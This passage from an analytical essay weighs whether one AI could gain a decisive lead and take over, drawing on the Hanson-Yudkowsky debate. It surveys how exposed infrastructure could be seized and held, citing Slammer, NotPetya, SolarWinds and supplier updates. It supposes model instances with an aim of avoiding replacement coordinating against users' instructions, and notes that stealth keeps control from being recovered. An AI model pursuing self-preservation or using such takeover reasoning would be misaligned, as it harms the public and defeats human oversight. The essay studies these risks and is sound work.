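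Bostrom also thought an AI would be better placed than a human government to use such a lead. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) sets out Bostrom's reasons before criticising them. Big organisations waste effort because their members put their own interests first, and they leak secrets because some members are disloyal. An AI whose parts all have the same goal would have neither problem. Human leaders may also hold back from conquest because they're unsure it would work, or because more power would hardly make them happier, while a machine built to get as much of something as possible might not hold back.

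A version of this argument is now common in AI policy, usually with a country as the winner. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls it the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to produce new weapons, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating. They assume that people will keep control of the superintelligence they build, but if people lose control, the same steps would put the machine in charge.

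In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. Much of his case has nothing to do with machines, so this isn't an estimate for the five steps above. He pointed to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and to problems such as arms races that a single authority could solve. He also thought wider use of cryptography might make a strongly centralised singleton harder to form.

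### Does a small lead grow?

According to the dominance doctrine, once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. Under the growth equation, the relative lead widens only if r is above 1, meaning growth is faster than exponential, which nobody has established. Suppose one project follows the same path as another, one unit of time behind. If r is 0.8, the leader starts with 2.5 times as much accumulated research as the follower, but the ratio falls to 1.8 at t = 4 and 1.4 at t = 10. If r is 1, the ratio stays at 2.7. If r is 1.2, it rises from about 3 to 32 at t = 4 and 243 at t = 4.5.

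A lead of a given length also matters more when growth is faster. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons now do, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.8 times as capable as the follower. If ability doubled every week, the same lead would amount to 13 doublings and make the leader about 8,000 times as capable.

All these figures assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is badly wrong. He debated it with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for the sound of an AI taking off. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky defining it as a local jump, over weeks or hours, to something far smarter than anything else around and able to produce decades' worth of human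 technology in a short time.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which improves its own tools in secret until it can emerge and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team had a huge head start on what was arguably the most powerful technology of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought the head start wasn't enough because a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

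Hanson applied the same idea to AI by separating a system's architecture, its most basic design, from its content, the smaller parts and knowledge it accumulates. If progress comes mostly from content, and firms share standards, trade and copy what works, the whole industry may grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, one project would need a series of powerful secrets about architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought was far too little. He estimated that a machine able to take over the world would have to match roughly ten billion people, which would require about 33 doublings from the level of one person before anyone else found out.

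Yudkowsky replied that economists treat minds as things that get cheaper but never change inside. A chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the size of a human's, but four chimpanzees together are not as intelligent as one person. A change in a mind's design can therefore matter far more than a change in the number of minds. He described three possible landscapes for a technology. In the smoothest, nobody wins everything even if nobody shares. In a steeper one, sharing prevents a single winner. In the last, there are "upward cliffs", where one more discovery gives somebody the option of taking over the world, however much everyone had shared before. He put AI in the last group.

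Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where he compares the lone-AI scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic and gives 15 reasons to doubt it. Muehlhauser (2016) published the extract as *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson answers the chimpanzee argument by arguing that people seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may need only a slightly better brain. He adds that architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research. Muehlhauser considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of the idea, but agreed with a reader who complained that the studies Hanson cites are weaker than his confident wording suggests.

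Developments since 2008 have weakened both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's positions. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, but systems that learn from raw text have overtaken it. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need little data and to be taught at first by a small group of programmers. Companies instead trained today's models on an enormous amount of human writing, which closely resembles what Hanson meant by content. Most of those models also descend from one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 and others then copied.

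The race between laboratories also looks more like Hanson's picture so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell very capable general models, and none is far ahead of the others. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the best OpenAI and Anthropic models were half a percentage point apart. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" in later cycles. No visible evidence supports this yet, though those later cycles have barely begun. Public models are also an imperfect guide, since a company can keep its strongest one for its own research.

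A close race doesn't refute Yudkowsky, though, because his claim is about what happens after an AI can do the research by itself. The outcome then depends on how long the lead is compared with the jump. A three-month lead would be decisive if the jump took two weeks, but would matter little if it took two years. Close rivals might also all reach that point within weeks of each other, and none of them could then stop to check whether its machine was safe without falling behind. *Racing to Ruin*, a game-theory paper on this problem by researchers at MIT and Columbia, finds that rival firms could slow down together if they had enough trust and transparency (described in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*).

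### Turning a lead into rule

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949. Wu uses this case to argue that even sole possession of a terrible weapon may not be decisive. A working bomb came nearly seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission, and it didn't give America control of the world. Wu adds that rivals need only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate. A defender of the single-winner argument can reply that American leaders chose not to use their monopoly for conquest, and that a machine might choose otherwise. The case therefore shows only that a four-year lead in an important weapon can pass without producing a world ruler.

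More intelligence may also give less advantage than people expect. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines a decisive advantage strictly, as having an effective answer to every possible move by the opponents. This is difficult to achieve because the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. In chess, for example, a typical position allows about 30 moves, so a program that checks every possibility needs about 30 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. A thousand times as much computing lets it look about two moves further, and a million times as much lets it look about four.

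Good chess programs skip most of the possibilities, so the real returns are better than this. But Takahashi still seems right that an AI slightly better at prediction than its rivals isn't safe from them, and that it would need orders of magnitude more computing power than anyone else to be safe. He also allows that one agent could gain a temporary advantage by chance and lock it in before the others catch up, leaving the world stuck with the result.

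*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes turning an AI lead into a decisive advantage as one of several difficult problems facing a national AI project, and lists how to do it among its open research questions. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the Foom debate. They don't think anyone has explained this step, even though they expect superintelligence soon and take the danger very seriously.

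They also describe a world in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects, or threaten to, so that no country gets far enough ahead. Countries must be able to see and reach each other's projects for this to work. That is fairly easy while training an advanced model takes many thousands of specialised chips, but it could become much harder if fewer were needed. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but weak enough for rival governments to get in.

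Hanson made a similar point in 2008, arguing that if a foom took two years and outsiders noticed it after one, the world might have a year to destroy the machine. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. He also pointed out that any number of rivals can use the same design at once, but they can't all use the same computing power. An AI that seized the world's poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs, which would make a lead in hacking much harder to copy than a lead in ideas. This argument assumes that the AI could break into those computers and keep control of them, and both assumptions need evidence from real networks.

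Yudkowsky offered a payoff table for an AI that has a decisive lead and no concern for people. The AI gets 10 units of whatever it values by sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 by taking over the universe. With those numbers, a takeover is worth trying if it has just over a 1% chance of success, even if failure leaves the AI with nothing. But if the AI could get most of what it wants from trade, so that ruling everything was worth only 12 units, the chance of success would have to exceed 83%. The table's conclusion depends on numbers that Yudkowsky made up for illustration, and an AI with several modest goals might have a very different table. Wu makes a related objection, that an AI with many objectives might not find world control the best way to serve them.

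Hanson also worried about the table because, he wrote, any new technology can look like the decisive battle of a total war, and a total war exists as soon as a substantial group believes it does. If every laboratory believes that the first to succeed will take everything, each has a reason to hide its work and refuse to cooperate. This secrecy would remove the leaks and trade that Hanson was relying on to keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead.

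### Worlds with many AIs

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether a single machine would take over. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services". One service translates, another designs chips, and another searches for flaws in the designs. Each does a limited job with limited time and resources. Some services develop new ones, so AI can speed up AI research and the whole collection can become superhuman, although no part of it rewrites itself or has a plan for the world.

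If Drexler is right, self-improvement could go extremely far without producing a system that could be the single agent. The usual objection is that people want agents. A company would rather hand a whole project to an agent than direct a hundred services itself, and somebody can always connect the services and give the combination a goal. Current practice partly supports both sides. One general model does the work that Drexler might have given to thousands of specialised systems, which counts against him. But companies mostly run it as separate instances, each with a limited task and limited permissions, which is close to what he had in mind.

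Takahashi describes two other worlds with many AIs. In his multipolar scenario, treaties or rivalry prevent a singleton, but one could still emerge later. In his ecosystem scenario, AIs stop improving before any of them can dominate, and they come to depend on each other and on people. Such an ecosystem could be beyond human control even with no single AI in charge, because nobody could switch it off, just as nobody can switch off the power grid, and its overall behaviour might be unpredictable.

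Yudkowsky made this point against Hanson, writing that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of people. He added that the group might then agree to exclude the slow, defenceless humans. Hanson replied that AIs would depend on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that wiping out humans would endanger those institutions. This is only slightly reassuring, since many societies have protected some people's property while taking everything from others.

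Language models have weakened one argument for many AIs. Paquette (2020) argued in *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence* that a lone AI couldn't learn quickly from books because people would first have to teach it what words mean. He estimated that it would need at least a year to reach the level of a high school diploma. Language models have since learned a great deal from text in months without that teaching. His alternative, in which each generation has several AIs that teach the next, is still possible, but slow learning from books is no longer a reason to expect it.

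### When are many machines one mind?

Suppose a million machines do end up running the world. Whether this counts as one intelligence depends on how they work together. Being connected isn't enough, since the internet connects people who hate each other. Acting as one agent seems to need three things:

- **Shared goals.** The parts want the same outcome and don't compete over it.
- **Shared information.** What one part learns reaches the other parts that need it.
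- **Timely joint decisions.** The parts can settle on a plan before circumstances change enough to spoil it.

A group can meet any of these three conditions without meeting the others. When a chess program plays against itself, the two sides run identical code but have opposite goals. A submarine crew out of radio contact shares its country's goals but lacks the latest news. A committee whose members have the same goals and the same reports can still take a month to decide how to respond to a fire. All three conditions come in degrees, so there may be no sharp line between one agent and many.

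Vinge thought that after the singularity, people might distinguish one self from another by the bandwidth between them, meaning how much information passes per second. Human minds are easy to count because speech and writing carry so little information between them. Machines could exchange information far faster, and because Vinge's minds can copy and merge parts of themselves, an AI might split into fifty to work on a hard problem and then merge back into one. He expected even a single strongly superhuman mind to be a "society of mind", the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's term for a mind made of many simpler agents, and he thought some of its parts would be very competent.

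Copying AI models is already routine. A million instances of one model resemble a single agent in that they start with the same knowledge and tendencies, but each gets its own instructions and reads its own documents. If a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate, one instance tries to lower the price and the other tries to raise it, so for practical purposes they are two agents. If one company instead gives all million instances parts of a single project, with a common memory and a coordinator, they are much closer to being one agent.

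The difficult case is a model that has picked up a lasting aim of its own in training, such as avoiding replacement. If this aim overrode users' instructions, the buyer's and seller's instances might stop opposing each other whenever it was at stake. They might not need to exchange messages, because they reason in much the same way and each could predict the other's choice by considering what it would do itself. They would share a goal if each aimed to keep the model in use, but if each aimed to keep itself running, they could end up fighting over computers. Controlled experiments are needed to find out whether real models have such aims and whether their instances cooperate.

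Large numbers of instances would be hard to coordinate even if they shared the same goals. A million instances form about 500 billion pairs, so they can't all keep each other informed. They would need something like a hierarchy, in which summaries go up and orders come down. The instance at the top would then know only the summaries, and those at the bottom would have to deal with details that no instance above them had seen. Good raised this problem of organisation in a footnote in 1962.

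If all advanced individuals came to accept the same basic values, Bostrom would count them and their values together as an "agency" and hence as a singleton, even without a government or a central machine. The EA Forum's entry on the subject similarly requires only that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent. Bostrom's singleton can also contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals, as a democracy does. A singleton therefore needn't be one mind, and a perfectly unified AI might not be a singleton, since it might be only one power among several. The idea of a single intelligence linked to everything requires both a unified mind and a singleton, and an argument for one doesn't establish the other.

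The "global brain" hypothesis holds that people, computers and the links between them already work as a kind of nervous system for the planet. People are something like its neurons, and web links that grow stronger with use resemble the connections in a brain that strengthen as it learns. Peter Russell popularized the phrase with a book in the early 1980s, and the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen later developed the idea into a research programme.

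The global brain is a reasonable description of how humanity solves some problems. No single person knows how to make a phone, but the firms that make phones collectively do, in a sense. Of the three conditions, though, the global brain does well only on shared information. Armies at war with each other send orders over the same cables, and the network as a whole has no procedure for deciding anything. People and companies can also gain from each other's ruin, unlike neurons, which live or die with the rest of the body. A network without plans can't try to take control of anything. A defender could say that brains contain competition too, and that markets settle prices without anybody deciding them, but a market price isn't a plan. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky complained that half of his interviewers asked him whether the internet would become intelligent once it was complex enough. He thought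 the idea appealed to people because it let them hope for AI without having to understand intelligence.

### The speed limit

Even if every part of a single machine intelligence shared the same goals, messages between distant parts would take time to arrive. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal takes at least 0.1 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth, about 20,000 kilometres away. A processor completes a step in roughly a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so it can complete about 100 million steps before its message arrives.

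The last column of this table slows everything down until one processor step takes a second.

| Signal to | One-way delay | Processor steps meanwhile | Wait if each step took a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far side of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 100 million | 3 years |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 1.3 billion | 41 years |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 180 billion to 1.3 trillion | 6,000 to 42,000 years |
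| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 130 million billion | 4.2 billion years |
| Across the galaxy | about 100,000 years | 3 billion trillion | 100 trillion years |

The last column exaggerates how isolated the machine's parts would be from each other, because a processor step isn't a thought. Takahashi puts the response time of the human brain at about 0.1 seconds, which is also the signal delay to the far side of the Earth. An AI spread over the whole planet could probably be about as unified as a person if it thought at about the speed of a person. To keep all its parts synchronised at every nanosecond, it would have to fit into a space about 30 centimetres across, because light travels no further in that time.

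How large a mind can be thus depends on how quickly it has to act. To consult a distant part and hear back takes a round trip, so if circumstances change in a time T and signals travel at speed v, the part can be at most

d = v × T / 2

away. For events that take a thousandth of a second, such as some automated share trades, d is about 100 kilometres of fibre. For events that take a second, the whole Earth is within range. An hour is enough to consult Mars by radio even when it is furthest away, and a century is enough to reach stars within 50 light years, in a galaxy about 100,000 light years wide. These are upper limits, since they leave no time for thinking or for a second question.

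Broken links make matters worse. Takahashi cites the CAP theorem, a result about distributed computer systems. Suppose an AI keeps copies of its plans on Earth and on Mars, and the link between them fails. The Mars copy can wait for the link to return, which makes it useless in an emergency, or it can act alone, in which case the two sets of plans may conflict. Better engineering can make failures rarer, but no design avoids this choice while the link is down. A related theorem shows that if messages can take any length of time and even one machine may fail, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the rest will ever agree. Takahashi notes that engineers can often work around both problems by waiting, but an AI with fast rivals may not have time to wait.

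The obvious solution to long communication delays is to send copies ahead and let them decide for themselves. Governments did much the same when letters between London and India took months, because a governor who waited for permission could lose a war before the reply arrived. The further away a part is, the more authority it needs, and the less sense it makes to treat it as part of a single mind. A large mind that wants to react quickly anywhere will therefore tend to split into semi-independent minds, even if they never disagree.

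Those minds might still act as one in many situations. Suppose the copies on Earth and Mars want the same thing and agree before they part that Earth will mine the even-numbered asteroids and Mars the odd-numbered ones. They can then cooperate for centuries without communicating, because each can predict from the plan what the other will do. Machines could probably keep their goals the same for longer than people can, because a computer can compare a stored goal with the original, bit by bit, and repair any damage, which no human colony has been able to do.

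The arrangement has problems when something happens that the plan doesn't cover. A copy on Mars that discovers one of its asteroids will hit a city on Earth can send a warning within minutes and help within months. But if a copy near another star discovers a better use for the whole galaxy, it has to act on its own or wait many thousands of years for the others to reply. By then, the copies may have learned such different things that they would pursue the same goal in different ways. Wording the goal identically for every copy wouldn't prevent this, just as sharing a constitution doesn't prevent judges from disagreeing. In the extreme case, Bostrom's definition allows many singletons to exist in the universe if they are too far apart ever to affect each other.

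## The record of networks: what is connected, what can be controlled and what has failed

The limits on a planet-sized mind would matter only to an AI that could already use the planet's machines. The market research firm IoT Analytics (2026) put the number of connected devices at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, with businesses accounting for 45% of connections. The figure covers the "internet of things", meaning networked objects such as meters, cameras and pumps, and excludes ordinary computers and phones. The firm forecasts 39 billion devices in 2030 and more than 50 billion by 2035, according to IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025).

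Strangers can't reach most of these devices directly. A smart light bulb sits behind a home router and mostly exchanges messages with its maker's server. Industrial control systems, the computers that open valves, start pumps and trip circuit breakers, matter most here. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 134,000 hosts running such systems were visible from the open internet in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. More than 40,000 were in the United States.

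That is roughly one for every 157,000 connected devices, though the two counts don't cover quite the same things. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, found that the number of exposed systems was flat, where Censys found a small rise. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, tries to explain why every count of one manufacturer's exposed controllers is different. The order of magnitude seems reliable, but not much more than that. The share of industrial control systems that is exposed is unknown, because nobody knows how many exist.

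The rest sit behind company firewalls or, in the most sensitive places, behind an air gap, which means they have no network link to the outside. Nuclear plants isolate the systems that shut down their reactors, and armed forces keep some of their networks separate. An air gap is a strong barrier, but people carry files and equipment across it. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, reached an Iranian uranium enrichment plant that had no internet connection and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, by outside estimates. People also connect isolated systems by accident. According to Censys, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned in July 2026 that operators and contractors had installed mobile modems on water systems without always documenting them. About 70% of the exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where a researcher who finds one often can't tell who owns it.

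### From access to control

To run a city's water supply, an AI would have to reach the controllers, get into them, work out what each one does, send commands that the equipment obeys, and keep doing so while the staff tried to stop it. Access covers only the first two steps, and attackers have tended to lose control of systems during the other three.

One barrier is that equipment varies from plant to plant. Two waterworks can connect the same controller to different pumps, so a setting that changes the water pressure in one town changes the chlorine in another. Breaking into a thousand identical controllers may take little more work than breaking into one, but learning to run a thousand different plants takes close to a thousand times the work. This barrier has worked well against human attackers. I expect it to be the weakest one against a superintelligence, which could assign a separate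 instance of itself to read each plant's manuals.

Whether a manual override works doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. In December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours, even though the companies' control software stayed damaged for much longer.

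Plants also have safety hardware that is separate from the main controls. In 2017, attackers got into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, one of the deepest known intrusions into an industrial system. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and the investigation of the shutdown exposed the attack. Some protections have no software to attack, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens when the pressure gets too high.

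Finally, operators notice when someone interferes with their systems. In late July 2026, attackers targeted the controls of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Cheek reports that in the town of Braham they disabled the computerised controls and briefly shut down the well and treatment plant. Elsewhere, according to Censys, operators were locked out, and some places had to issue boil-water notices and run their systems by hand for extended periods. The attacks did real harm, but once towns were running their water systems without the computers, the attackers had little control over the water.

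Breaking a machine takes much less knowledge than running it. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for sabotaging the refrigeration of some 700 supermarkets. Investigators found one make of refrigeration controller among the compromised equipment, and its manufacturer had stopped issuing security fixes for it in March. An AI whose only goal was to do damage, or to threaten it, could skip most of the hard steps.

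An AI that wanted to keep what it took would face a further problem. Say it gains g new systems a day, and people recover a fraction f of its holdings each day. The number it holds stops growing when gains equal losses:

holdings = g / f

If a campaign compromised 10,000 new systems a day and defenders recovered 10% of all compromised systems daily, the total would level off at 100,000. If they recovered 1% daily, it would level off at a million. These numbers are invented, but they show why stealth matters so much, since the recovery rate is zero for systems that nobody knows are compromised.

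### Slammer: a limit that speed couldn't move

The Slammer worm, which Vinge had in mind when he imagined a takeoff lasting hours, is the best test of how far speed alone gets an intruder. It began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. CAIDA (2003), a research group that measures internet traffic, found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the outbreak from traffic records and shows that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

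A worm that picks its targets at random follows a standard equation. If I is the number of infected machines, V the number that have the flaw, and k the speed of spread, then

dI/dt = k × I × (1 − I/V)

Growth is exponential while I is small and stops when I reaches V. With a larger k, the worm reaches V sooner but still cannot exceed it.

Slammer's spread was limited by the small number of machines that had the flaw it exploited. Moore and colleagues counted at least 75,000 infected machines and thought the true number was higher. *Internet growth*, a table of historical counts, lists 171,638,297 internet hosts in January 2003, so the counted machines were about 0.04% of the total. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or two minutes and 20 seconds at the worm's early rate. The real worm took longer because its own traffic clogged the networks it was using. At the early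 rate, eleven more doublings would have taken another minute and a half and covered every host on the internet, if they had all had the flaw.

In July 2001, the number of machines infected by the earlier Code Red worm doubled every 37 minutes, over 200 times slower than Slammer. But Code Red infected nearly five times as many machines because more of them had the flaw it used. It reached more than 359,000, about one in 350 of the hosts then online.

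The Slammer worm disabled the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, knocked out part of Bank of America's cash machine network and caused airlines to cancel flights, all through the volume of traffic it generated. It carried no instructions to damage anything and had no means of operating a cash machine. Recovery was fairly easy because many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour and restarting a machine cleared it from memory. A patch that Microsoft had published six months earlier would have prevented the outbreak.

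Moore and colleagues noted that the blocking began long after the worm had reached nearly every computer it could infect, so it reduced congestion without saving any machines. They added that a worm which stopped sending traffic after ten minutes could have stayed on 75,000 computers, and that people might have needed hours or days to identify it. They concluded that only automatic defences could respond to attacks this fast.

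### NotPetya and CrowdStrike: the reach of a trusted supplier

NotPetya did far more damage. It began in June 2017 with a tampered update to an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used, and spread through the internal networks of companies that did business there. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims had no working way to get their files back. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

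After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and did it in ten days. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the volume of goods it moved fell by only 20% in that time, because staff handled the rest by hand. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline, which saved the only surviving copy of the directory its network used to identify users.

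It's hard to say what NotPetya implies about control, because the attackers plainly didn't want any. They wiped the computers, which made them as useless to the attackers as to the owners. The attack does show that a very large firm can lose nearly all its computers at once and still carry on most of its business, at least if its staff remember how to do the work.

The largest of these failures was caused by a faulty software update, not an attack. The security firm CrowdStrike sent the update to its customers on 19 July 2024, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. That is over 100 times Slammer's total, though less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to go to them, or talk users through the repair, one machine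 at a time. About 97% were working again within a week. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days, and the insurance analysts at Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest American companies.

Customers had installed CrowdStrike's software themselves and given it deep access to their machines, so it needed no flaw to get in. An AI would probably reach many systems faster through a few suppliers whose updates everybody accepts than by going through billions of devices one at a time. People noticed CrowdStrike's mistake at once because it made screens go blue, but a less visible change could last much longer. In 2020, spies sent a tampered update to about 18,000 customers of the American software company SolarWinds, and nobody detected it for most of the year.

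Even then, according to the White House, the spies went on to break into only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, fewer than 1% of those who had received the update. They may not have wanted the others. But following up on each victim also takes skilled people, and a shortage of them partly explains why past attackers took control of far fewer systems than they could access. An AI with thousands of instances to spare wouldn't have that shortage.

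### More flaws, and slower repair

Slammer used only one flaw, so its small reach is less reassuring if an AI could use many at once, and the number of known flaws has risen sharply. The standard public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number. The security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, checked this against another tracker, which had 97,664 the next morning and 48,150 for the whole of 2025. In June, an international association of security teams had forecast only about 66,000 for the year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026). Better record-keeping explains some of the rise, but VulnCheck attributes most of it to people searching code with AI.

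If each flaw exists on a share s of machines, and the flaws are scattered independently of each other, then an attacker with n flaws can reach a share

1 − (1 − s)^n

of all machines. With Slammer's share of 0.04%, one flaw reaches one machine in 2,300. A thousand such flaws would reach about 35% of machines, and 5,000 would reach nearly 90%. This is far too generous to the attacker, since real flaws cluster in the same programs, many are minor, and firewalls hide most machines. But it does mean that the limit which stopped Slammer was a limit on worms with a single way in.

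Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws that researchers find, according to VulnCheck, which says the share has been stable. At a stable share, twice as many flaws found means twice as many exploited. The evidence on whether the number exploited has doubled is mixed. In July, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported no rise in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that VulnCheck counted nearly 500 in the first half of the year. By mid-November, Clubic reports, VulnCheck had added 1,363 in 2026. If the firm counted both the same way, the monthly average more than doubled after June.

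Exploitation is also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck saw the first attempt to exploit the flaws in the refrigeration controllers one hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US database. The attempt came from opportunists with no link to the French sabotage.

Software companies are repairing flaws much faster than they were two years ago. Microsoft's October 2026 update fixed more than 1,400, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that attackers were already using just one of them, and that Microsoft credits large language models for the volume. Up to then, only 26 Microsoft flaws had been added that year to the government's list of exploited flaws.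 The difficulty is in installing the fixes, because companies often have to test each update first in case it breaks something.

Anthropic (2026) publishes unusually detailed figures on what happens to flaws after an AI finds them. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gives selected companies access to its Mythos models to look for flaws in important software, and it also searches open-source code itself. Its figures for open-source flaws on 2 November were:

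| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates its models had found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so the reports at each stage are not always a subset of those at the stage before. Maintainers had patched about 12% of what they received, which is under 2% of what the models flagged. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step and that a published patch may not be widely installed.

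VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in the same ledger, alongside 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. The lower figure probably reflects the public entries, which show details only after a disclosure deadline has passed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, thinks part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading, and notes that the ledger never includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. VulnCheck's point about the burden on volunteers is better supported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, reviewed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws.

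So far, AI seems to have helped defenders more than attackers, because the big software companies can use it on their own code first. Google's staff had found 401 of the 433 flaws that one Chrome update fixed in July. But Chrome installs updates automatically, unlike a water pump, and Slammer's victims had left an available patch uninstalled for six months. A machine that finds flaws faster than people can install repairs would have a growing number of unrepaired flaws to choose from, and a hostile machine wouldn't report the ones it found.

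### Cryptography as a barrier

Some protections rely on mathematics rather than flawless code. Most devices accept an update only if it carries a digital signature, a number that is practically impossible to produce without the maker's secret key. Encryption protects passwords and commands in a similar way. If an AI could break the mathematics behind signatures and encryption, it could pose as any supplier and would have much less need to search for flaws in code.

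AI has begun to find weaknesses here too. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal model found the results. The main one is a quantum computer attack on certain structured lattice problems. Its running time grows much more slowly with problem size than cryptographers had assumed. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems.

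The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, wrote in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the two American standards for lattice cryptography. The group expects the attack to improve but still advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Much less is public about a more worrying development. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use led US officials to urge a faster switch that same week, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

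For now, cryptography remains a barrier, though a less certain one than a year earlier. Replacing a broken method means updating billions of devices, many of which will never get an update. Strong cryptography also doesn't help when somebody hands over a password or an attacker has taken over the supplier.

### Control that people hand over

People often have good reasons to give an AI control of a system, and then it wouldn't have to break in. In 2018, Google let an AI system from its subsidiary DeepMind directly adjust the cooling in several data centres, where it had previously only made recommendations to staff. The system cut the energy used for cooling by about 30%. Engineers limited what the system could do, and operators could take over at any time.

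Power grids have relied on automatic controls for decades, because a fault can spread faster than a person can react. So far, grids use AI mostly for forecasting, such as predicting solar output over the next few hours, and human controllers make many of the larger decisions. Finance is more automated, with programs placing most of the orders on major stock exchanges. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes before anyone stopped it, and the firm had to be rescued. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, and a five-second automatic pause in one futures market was enough to start the recovery. Neither case involved a superintelligence, and in both, the people in charge had the authority to intervene but were too slow to use it.

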